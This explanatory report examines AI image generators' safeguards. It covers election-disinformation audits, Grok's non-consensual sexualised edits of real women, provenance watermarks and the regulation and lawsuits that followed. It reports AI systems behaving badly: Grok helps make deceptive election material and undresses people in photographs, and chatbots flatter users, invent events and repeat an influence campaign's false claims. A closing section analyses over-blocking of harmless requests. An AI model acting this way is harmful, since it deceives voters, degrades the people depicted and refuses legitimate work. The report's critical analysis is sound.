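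OpenAI reported much lower failure rates in its own test of Images 2.5. One version showed an unsafe picture for 0.35 percent of political prompts, compared with 1.06 percent for Images 2.0. Those percentages are consistent with one and three failures in a set of 282 prompts, so they don't establish an improvement. Auditors count any picture that supports a falsehood, while OpenAI counts only violations of its own policy. This difference explains some of the gap between 0.35 and 80 percent, but probably not all of it, because OpenAI says its safeguards should stop fabricated depictions of real people.

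### Why chatbots reject a myth and then illustrate it

The Brennan Center also tested whether six chatbots would endorse election conspiracy theories in text. Its researchers posed as users sympathetic to the theories, borrowing claims and backgrounds from real election deniers, and kept pressing after the first answer. All six rejected every theory. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said this surprised him because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. The chatbots flattered the users, often praising their patriotism, but still gave them the facts.

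The details were less reliable. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. For example, Claude correctly said that one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

The gap between text and pictures is understandable. The question of whether voting machines are rigged has a true answer, which fact-checkers and courts have written down many times. A request for a picture of a worker opening a voting machine makes no claim, so a chatbot can draw it without contradicting any known fact. An output check then compares the picture with the provider's policy, not with what happened.

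Most chatbots refused when the researchers openly asked for help producing deceptive election material in bulk. The chat models could therefore recognise the project when the conversation described it, but a request for a single scene usually doesn't reveal that purpose. Grok, the exception, warned that some of the material could cause civil unrest but helped anyway. In one run it replied that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". Norden suspects that it was relying on the instructions xAI has published for it. In a later run Grok left out that remark but still helped.

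Different versions of the same product can also behave differently. In the spring, the slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a mark identifying it as fictional, and refused to remove the mark. The faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had closed this gap by October, when the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused.

A provider could narrow the gap between its handling of text and pictures by having the chat model check whether a realistic picture would serve as evidence for a well-known falsehood. Norden points out that the themes of election falsehoods hardly change from one election to the next, which would make such a check practical. It would do little against new lies about a particular candidate, because there are no fact-checks of them until after they have spread.

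### Did the fakes change beliefs or votes?

None of these audits tracked what happened to images after the chatbot generated them. The warnings in 2024 were much worse than what happened. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) reported that fact-checks of AI images in X's Community Notes were rising by 130 percent a month. At that rate, the number would have grown about 22,000-fold in a year, so the figure can only have described a short rise from a small base.

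*‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), a review of the campaign by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that most viral falsehoods used older techniques. People posted text, put false captions on real pictures, or edited genuine footage without AI to change its meaning, making what fact-checkers call "cheap fakes". Meta said that AI content about politics and social issues made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. That figure covers only posts that fact-checkers chose and could identify, but the true share would have to be many times higher for AI to be the main problem.

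Foreign governments didn't depend on AI pictures either. A Russian network hired an actress to claim on video that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. In October 2026, OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation whose operatives had used ChatGPT mainly to write. They had placed almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters.

The AI pictures that spread in 2024 mostly matched what people already believed. After Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, users flooded social media with AI pictures on the theme. Michigan Public reported that an image of a crying child with a puppy, supposedly a survivor of Hurricane Helene, drew millions of views even after people had questioned its origin. Many people who share such pictures may be expressing anger at a government rather than reporting an event. That would limit how much the pictures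 persuade anyone, but also how much labelling them could achieve.

The safeguards may, however, have contributed to this reassuring result. OpenAI and Meta said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates, and Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, credits such precautions with part of the outcome. Both OpenAI and Google have since dropped their blocks on public figures, so the lack of serious trouble in 2024 does not prove that the looser rules are safe.

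The objection has some force, but anyone who wanted a fake image of Harris in 2024 could have used Grok, which produced images for most of the false stories NewsGuard tested it with. Most people spreading falsehoods did not make such fakes, so a shortage of realistic pictures does not seem to have limited them.

AI material was more common in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted more than 220 ads that used AI-generated material, most without disclosing it, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, found it unclear whether such ads would bring out voters. NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes, but not all of them involved AI. EconoTimes also notes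 that neither this count nor the Brennan Center's tests measures whether anyone voted differently.

AI images have become common in national campaigns, but they have not been shown to affect a result. Local races could be more vulnerable. The Atlantic Council (2024) warned that contests with little national coverage may be less resilient than a presidential one. Millions of people can examine a fake photograph of a presidential candidate within hours, but nobody might have the time to check one of a candidate for county clerk, in a race that a few hundred votes can decide.

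### Doubting real pictures

Fakes can also give people a reason to dismiss genuine pictures. In August 2024 Trump falsely said that AI had produced a photograph of the crowd at a Harris rally. He had earlier made the same false claim about a video montage of his own gaffes. Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI when CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum.

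These cases show that politicians use the excuse, but not how many voters believed it or whether those voters would have accepted another excuse just as readily. The effect is harder to measure than belief in a fake, because someone who doubts a real photograph may just ignore it. Refusing requests would hardly help, since the excuse works as long as people know that convincing fakes exist somewhere. Chatbots could make the problem worse if people use them to check pictures, because chatbots sometimes call real footage fake.

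### The case for drawing political pictures

Schiff and two colleagues keep a database of political deepfakes, and most of the incidents in it were satire. Many of the others exaggerated familiar insults by showing Harris as a communist or Trump as a fascist. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians this way. A filter that refused all such requests would mostly refuse jokes and opinions.

Politicians also use the tools to depict themselves. An advertisement for Andrew Cuomo's 2025 New York mayoral campaign showed him driving a subway train and washing the windows of a skyscraper. Viewers were unlikely to believe it. Anika Collier Navaroli, who teaches journalism at Columbia and has worked in content moderation, told CJR that such videos are "normalizing something that's going to be really bad when used in malicious ways". She may be right that people get used to the technique, but that is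 a weak reason to refuse an obvious fantasy. Refusal would also most restrict people without money, such as a student newspaper that wanted to mock Cuomo but could not hire a film editor, as he could have.

Intent is the hardest thing to judge. A political operative planning a hoax could type the same prompt as a civics teacher who wants an example of a fake image, and could also claim to be a teacher.

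The provider can judge the picture's form more easily. A cartoon of an official shredding ballots can convey the same accusation as a photograph, but nobody can present it as proof that the shredding happened. For most users, ChatGPT's switch to cartoons is therefore better than a refusal. Satirists can still make their joke, although teachers cannot use a drawing to give pupils practice at spotting realistic fakes. Forged government documents are a clearer case for refusal, because very few honest uses need a real department's letterhead.

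Ahmed argues that some substitutions are too weak and that companies should sometimes refuse outright. When the Brennan Center asked Runway, another image generator, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew ordinary letters instead of ballots. Gemini later changed the letters back to ballots. The example is stronger evidence against Gemini's filtering than against Runway's. An outright refusal by Runway would not have stopped the researchers, because Gemini also generated election fakes itself.

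### How signed metadata works

If a provider does make a realistic picture, it can attach a record of where the picture came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and OpenAI uses it for ChatGPT's images. It works in four steps:

1. The generator writes a manifest, a short record that names the tool and states that AI made the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a long number that changes if anyone alters a single pixel, and adds it to the manifest.
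3. The company signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the company.
4. A website or app that receives the file calculates the hash again, uses the company's public key to check the signature, and confirms that a trusted body issued the certificate.

If all the checks succeed, the reader knows which company signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. Forging the signature without the secret key is practically impossible. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries a history of changes. Some cameras sign photographs as they take them, which could help a photographer defend a genuine picture that a politician calls fake.

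The manifest is easily lost because it is stored separately from the picture's pixels. A screenshot is a new file with similar pixels and no manifest, and many websites discard metadata when they compress uploads to save space. A valid manifest is therefore strong evidence that AI made a picture, but a missing one is almost no evidence of how the picture was made.

### How an invisible watermark works

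An invisible watermark is embedded in an image's pixels. OpenAI adds Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, to pictures from Images 2.5, whether people make them in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex or through its service for developers. It says the watermark complements C2PA.

A simplified example shows why such a mark can survive when metadata does not. Suppose the generator makes each pixel very slightly lighter or darker, by an amount a, according to a secret pattern. A detector that knows the pattern adds up the brightness of the pixels that should be lighter and subtracts the brightness of those that should be darker. In an unmarked picture the two sums nearly cancel. In a marked one the tiny differences accumulate, and the strength of the signal is

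z = a × √N / s

Here N is the number of pixels, s is the standard deviation of their brightness, and z is how many standard deviations the result is above what chance would produce. If a = 0.5 and s = 50 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the picture has one million pixels, then z = 0.5 × 1,000 / 50 = 10, although no viewer could see the change. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area halves z to 5. If compression also halves the pattern's strength, z falls to 2.5, which is too weak to rely on.

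SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, and Google DeepMind designed it to survive common changes such as cropping and compression. The mark also often remains readable in a screenshot, which keeps most of the pixel information. But every watermark weakens as the picture loses quality, and a detector needs a cut-off to decide whether a picture is marked. In the simplified example, a cut-off of z = 4 would wrongly flag about 32,000 of every billion unmarked pictures. A cut-off of z = 6 would wrongly flag about one, but would usually miss the picture cropped to a quarter.

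### From a mark to a visible label

Either kind of mark helps viewers only once someone reads it and tells them. On a social network, the platform has to look for the mark when a user uploads a picture and then display a label. Meta uses C2PA and other industry signals to label the AI material it detects, according to EconoTimes. Before the 2024 election, TikTok announced automatic labels for some AI content.

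The share of AI pictures that end up with a label is the product of several smaller shares:

labelled share = m × k × r

In an invented example, 70 percent of AI pictures come from tools that add a mark, 60 percent of those marks survive until upload, and the platform reads and displays 50 percent of the surviving marks. These shares multiply, so only 21 percent of AI pictures would get a label, even though each step works at least half the time.

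The real figure is hard to establish. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, reviewed six social networks before the midterms and found that the companies disclose little about how their AI features work or how they test them, EconoTimes reports. Outsiders can upload marked pictures and count the labels, but that estimates only r and part of k. The share is also likely to be lower for deceptive pictures than for harmless ones, because people planning a hoax have more reason to choose an open-weight model that adds no mark.

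Chatbots could also read the marks, and people increasingly ask them whether a picture is real. In the Brennan Center's first tests they were very bad at this, even with pictures they had made themselves, and some made up events and presented them as real to explain the picture. A California law then began requiring provenance data in AI images on 2 August 2026. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was the only chatbot in their later tests that read the metadata. Its answers improved, and it became more careful, reporting what the metadata contained and advising users to look for other evidence. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that two months later most other chatbots still did not look for the labels.

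Norden's explanation is that a company may use a format that other companies' tools can't read, so OpenAI's detector might miss Gemini's mark. OpenAI's use of SynthID should make this problem easier to solve, since two of the largest providers now put the same kind of watermark in their images. They would still have to let each other's chatbots and the social networks run the detector.

### Pictures that a label cannot fix

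A label also has to be noticeable. In 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny capitals in a bottom corner, where many voters would miss them, according to The American Prospect (2026). The posts were real but Talarico had never recorded himself reading them, so even a viewer who noticed the label would have had to work out which part was invented.

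A cruder fake later targeted Talarico. The day after early voting began, a Russia-linked video, probably AI-made, accused him of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Any mark on the original video is lost when a chatbot restates the claims in its own words.

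Provenance marks record how a picture was made, not whether it is true. An old photograph of a flood captioned with today's date is misleading, but it would correctly receive no AI label. If a news photographer uses AI to remove dust from a genuine picture, the picture might get a label that leads readers to distrust it. People who learn to expect labels on fakes may also trust unlabelled fakes more.

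A picture can do harm even when everyone knows it comes from AI. Activists opposed to the American immigration agency ICE have shared pictures of masked officers that AI had supposedly "unmasked". The American Prospect calls the tactic ill-advised, because the model invents the features hidden by the mask. The invented face could resemble a real man who has never worked for the agency, and his neighbours could mistake him for the officer. The people sharing these pictures were open about using AI, so a label would have given viewers no new information.

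A label is even less use to a person whom someone has undressed in a generated image. When Grok's account posts such a picture on X, as it did with pictures of Maddie and many other women, viewers can already see where it came from. C2PA metadata might help the police find out which tool made the picture, and a watermark could help a platform find copies, but neither undoes the humiliation of having colleagues see it. The provider has to stop these images before anyone receives them.

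## What the law requires of image filters

Few laws require providers to filter the images they generate, although a fake nude has to be stopped before anyone receives it. Most cover things such as the published image, the person who asked for it, or the personal data in the original photograph. The European Union goes further. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned offering image generators that foreseeably make fake nudes and lack adequate safeguards.

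| Rule or case | What it acts on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States | Published intimate images | Removal duty in force since May |
| Creation offence, United Kingdom | People who make intimate images or ask for them | In force since February |
| AI Act ban, EU | Image generators | In force; official guidelines still in draft |
| Digital Services Act case, EU | X's assessment and control of risks | Unresolved |
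| Ofcom investigation, United Kingdom | X's duties on illegal content and complaints | Open at the last update, in October |
| Privacy Commissioner's investigation, Canada | Use of personal information | Findings published in June |
| Virginia and Oregon lawsuits | Safety promises and, in Oregon, weak safeguards | Unresolved |

### Removing published images

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic one made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must remove copies too, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The FTC enforces this duty and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down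 your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a site where they can report platforms that miss the deadline.

The Act gives chatbot providers little reason to improve their filters. The removal duty mainly covers services that host material from users, so it doesn't apply to a picture that ChatGPT shows to one person until someone posts the picture elsewhere. Grok can publish an altered photograph on X within minutes, and X then has two days from the victim's request to remove it.

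Much of the imagery Grok generated in January 2026 would not qualify for removal under the Act. Its definition of an intimate image generally requires uncovered genitals, a woman's bare nipple or sexual activity. The definition probably doesn't cover the bikini pictures that strangers made of Maddie, the student who reported the pictures to X and got no reply.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned platforms on 9 September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Image matching can find copies of a known picture, but not a new one that a chatbot makes from the same photograph.

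### Punishing the people who make them

British law also punishes making the picture. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has been an offence since February 2026 to intentionally create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. A man who uses a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photo can therefore commit a crime even if he never shows anyone the result. The British definition of an intimate image is broader than the American one because it includes people in underwear or transparent clothing. It is less clear whether an ordinary bikini counts.

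Canada's Criminal Code forbids publishing a real intimate image without consent, and the government introduced a bill in December 2025 to extend that offence to deepfakes. The offence concerns distribution, so it would not apply to someone who made a fake of an adult and kept it private. By contrast, Canadian law on child abuse material covers both making and sharing synthetic images.

These offences make users responsible, as Musk and X say they should be. Techdirt noted in July that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. But thousands of people asked Grok to undress someone, and many of them were anonymous or in other countries. Prosecutors could pursue only a small share of them, while xAI could have refused all their requests with one effective filter.

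### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the new ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers CSAM. A provider breaks the law by offering a system in either of these situations:

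1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with an undressing app.
2. Such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok have to satisfy the second test. The regulation's preamble lists safeguards that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and letting people report images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material.

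A provider will therefore need test results to defend itself, and will struggle to do so if rivals' products refuse requests that its own accepts. But the regulation sets no maximum failure rate. Nobody yet knows whether a system that fails on one in 200 hostile prompts is adequate, or who would choose the prompts. The European Commission is inviting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

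The ban covers a much narrower range of images than the scandal that preceded it. It does not apply to realistic pictures in which the intimate parts remain covered, so an edit that puts a stranger in an opaque bikini does not break it. This keeps virtual fitting rooms legal, but it also means this rule does not protect Maddie. The ban also excludes cartoonish bodies, people nobody can identify, and edits to an existing nude that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, such as replacing the background.

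The AI Act also mostly excludes individual users, because its rules for people who use a system do not apply to personal, non-professional activity. If a teenager uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate, that is a matter for national criminal law.

Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme because the developer cannot control what people do with downloaded copies. In April 2026 the non-profit AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that developers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The final text partly reflects this position. Whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on how the developer released the system, and the developer need only take reasonable corrective measures when users get round them. It is unclear whether deleting a safety checker, which can take a single line of code, is a "significant technical modification".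 If it isn't, a developer may have to remove the ability from the model itself.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Seven percent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue would be about $1.3 billion, more than three times the probable litigation losses it has reported. A fine of that size is large enough to affect decisions about Grok, if regulators are willing to impose it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but small operators outside Europe will be harder to fine than SpaceX.

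In December 2025, the British government announced its own plan to ban undressing tools and faced the same problem of defining them. A tool sold for undressing people is easy to identify, but a law that covers general image editors that can also do it needs a standard for their safeguards.

### Duties to assess risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission opened a case about Grok under the DSA in January 2026. The case was still unresolved on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called it a critical test of the law.

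Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it, which would make the omission harder to defend than if Grok were merely another company's product. This classification seems clearly right for the @Grok account, which posts on X under other people's photographs, but is more debatable for the separate Grok app.

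She also asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules. But each law covers cases the other does not. The AI Act ban applies to a small undressing website, while the DSA's risk duties do not. The DSA requires platforms to consider gender-based violence and the protection of minors, so the Commission can ask X about degrading bikini pictures that the AI Act ban leaves out.

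Ofcom's investigation in Britain has exposed a different gap. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later, according to its update on the scope of the law (Ofcom, 2026). The duties at issue include assessing risks before changing a service, taking steps to keep people from seeing the most serious illegal content, and removing illegal content quickly (Taylor Wessing, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, announced an audit two weeks later in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts, and in October narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting.

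Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for services where people encounter one another's content. The Act therefore covers a picture that @Grok posts in a thread, but may not cover an identical picture that the Grok app shows to one person. This mattered because xAI tightened the checks on X before those on its own website and app. The government said in February that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

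### Personal data

Privacy law can apply to any photograph of an identifiable person, whether or not the altered version shows nudity. It is therefore one of the few areas of law that clearly cover an image altered to put a stranger in a bikini, or one in which Grok removed a Muslim woman's hijab.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner used privacy law to examine Grok's image filters directly. In June 2026 he found against X Corp. and xAI because they had not shown that their safeguards worked. The law does not let him impose fines, but the companies promised him statistics and audits, which could be more useful than a fine to outsiders who want to know how well the filters work.

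The British and Irish data protection authorities opened inquiries in February 2026. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* lists the British inquiry among several that followed Ofcom's. Both authorities can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Irish authority is X's lead regulator for most of the EU because X's European base is in Dublin.

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

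No American federal law sets a minimum standard for image filters, so Virginia and Oregon relied on ordinary consumer protection law when they sued on 23 November 2026. Both states named SpaceX, X Corp. and the two companies formerly called xAI. According to Popular AI, both states argue that people who chose to use Grok, or to put their photographs on X, had reason to expect the protection the companies had promised. If the safeguards were much weaker than claimed, those people made their decisions based on false information.

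Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and intentionally concealed risks. A company that had made no promises about safeguards might avoid most of that claim. Oregon goes further and argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield says the lack of safety measures "was considered a feature, not a bug".

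Oregon's additional claim comes close to asserting a general duty to filter. It is harder to prove than a broken promise, which a court can check against what Grok did. To decide whether a filter was unconscionably weak, a court needs some idea of an acceptable filter, and Oregon's consumer law has no list like the one in the EU's preamble. The refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama in Reuters' tests could serve as a benchmark.

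X's safety team replied on the day of the lawsuits that its rules forbid such images, that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that the company had since strengthened them. Pointing to the rules may help the states, since a rule the product did not enforce is part of what they call misleading. The claim that users bypassed the safeguards conflicts with AI Forensics' finding that simple, direct requests worked.

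The possible penalties depend on how the courts count violations. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. Ten thousand violations would cost at most $25 million in Virginia and $250 million in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, which may not mean one violation per picture. Court orders to change the product could matter more than the penalties.

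If the states win, other providers may publish fewer claims about their safeguards, because states could test each one. That would be a loss, since providers already publish so little about them. But an exact failure rate, with a description of the test, is much easier to defend than a general assurance that a product is safe.

People depicted in Grok's images, including Ashley St. Clair, have also sued. Vergnolle cites one complaint that xAI did not use "industry-standard guardrails" and another accusation that it trained Grok on CSAM. Neither allegation is proven. The first resembles an ordinary product liability claim, in which the plaintiff argues that a safer design was available and the company chose not to use it. Private plaintiffs can recover money for their injuries, which most regulators cannot obtain for them, but they have to show how the images harmed them, often by describing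 the abuse again in court.

### Whether American immunity covers Grok's pictures

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most claims over what their users post. It bars treating a service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", a term that includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Grok's protection therefore depends on whether the user alone created the altered photograph.

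xAI has a reasonable argument that the user did. The user chose the victim, supplied or selected the photograph, and typed the instruction, while Grok applied the same tool to everyone's requests. Courts have often protected services that offer neutral tools, even when some people use them unlawfully. Photo-editing software does not become the author of a forgery.

The argument against immunity is stronger. In a 2008 case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In a fake nude, the unlawful part is the body, which Grok generated without the user providing it. On X, Grok's own account then published the result. Section 230's two original sponsors have said they did not intend it to cover generative AI, but their opinion does not bind judges, and the Supreme Court has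 not decided the question.

Whether Section 230 protects a company may depend on whether it made the picture or only hosted it. If someone makes a fake with Grok and uploads it to another social network, that network is probably immune for hosting it, apart from its duties under the Take It Down Act. xAI would have a much weaker claim to immunity for having made it. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, and the state lawsuits try to avoid it by focusing on the companies' own promises and design choices.

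### What pressure on xAI achieved

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did the same within the week. After the company promised better safeguards, the Philippines restored access on 21 January, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia, with conditions, on 1 February.

X announced its worldwide ban on revealing edits on 14 January, while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking Grok. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* describes the ban as a response to a widespread backlash. The timing suggests that pressure worked, but it doesn't show which pressure, because Ofcom had opened its case two days earlier, California was starting an inquiry, and newspapers were reporting new victims daily.

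The governments appear to have accepted the company's promises before the filters worked. When Reuters repeated its test in late January, after two of the three countries had restored access, Grok still complied with most of the requests. Reuters did not report any tests in South-East Asia, where Grok might have behaved differently. Requiring Grok to pass a test before lifting the block would have given a government more evidence than the company's promises. The blocks also cut off everyone who used Grok for homework or translation.

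Ofcom was more cautious. On 15 January it called X's new measures "a welcome development" and continued its investigation (Ofcom, 2026). This kept pressure on X without cutting off anyone's access to the service, but the case was still open nine months later. Vergnolle reports that the American government, meanwhile, is pressing European regulators to enforce the DSA less.

### Censorship, free speech and over-blocking

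Musk responded to the British government's threats in January by writing that it wanted "any excuse for censorship". A serious version of this charge is that undressing websites had operated for years without national blocks, and governments acted quickly only when the tool belonged to an outspoken political opponent whose network carries criticism of them. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) notes that the two attorneys general who sued in November are both Democrats. If a state can block a whole service over some of its pictures, it can use the same power against opinions it dislikes.

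The charge is fairest against the national blocks, which also removed Grok's answers about news and politics. It is weak against the investigations, because regulators could ask why a chatbot undressed strangers without objecting to anyone's opinion. Grok was also making far more of these images than the undressing websites were, which is enough to explain why regulators turned to it first. The Commission sent its questions to Google, Apple and Meta on the first day of the new EU ban.

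Some laws face free-speech challenges. xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against undressing technology. Mike Masnick, who has no sympathy for Grok's pictures, argued on Techdirt that the law is "ridiculously overbroad" and clearly unconstitutional. The general objection is that the First Amendment protects making pictures as well as publishing them. A law against a tool restricts the tool before anyone has misused it, and a badly drafted one also stops an artist from painting a model who has agreed to pose. A federal judge struck down two California laws on political deepfakes in 2025.

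Laws on intimate images have a better record in court. Several state supreme courts, including Minnesota's in 2020, have upheld bans on sharing real intimate pictures without consent, because the privacy interest is strong and the bans were narrow. A fake nude harms its subject in much the same way, although it reveals no true fact about her body. The EU's regulation defends its ban against the free-speech objection on similar grounds, namely that it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, allows those made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards. An American ban with the same limits might still fail, because European courts balance speech against privacy differently, but it would have a much better chance than a ban on every tool that can draw a naked body.

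Liability can also make filters too strict. Providers can be fined for missing a violation, but no law discussed here makes them pay for blocking a harmless request. If a provider comes to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false block, rather than 19 times, its threshold for blocking falls from a 5 percent chance of a violation to 1 percent. The filter then starts to refuse requests that are 98 percent likely to be harmless. A midwife whose request for a leaflet illustration was refused would have no one to appeal to. Removal duties create a similar imbalance. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove a lawful picture in good faith, and President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself.

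Providers previously had too little incentive to block fake nudes, because most of the harm fell on people who were not their customers. A fine that reflects that harm moves a provider's threshold for refusing requests closer to the best one for society, and extra refusals are a problem only beyond that point. If a provider is fined for every forbidden picture, however careful it was, it has reason to refuse anything doubtful. The EU instead judges the safeguards as a whole, so a provider with a good filter need not worry about being fined for one unforeseeable miss. But the regulation only requires providers to show that their filters stop forbidden material, not to measure how many medical drawings or artistic nudes the same filters refuse.
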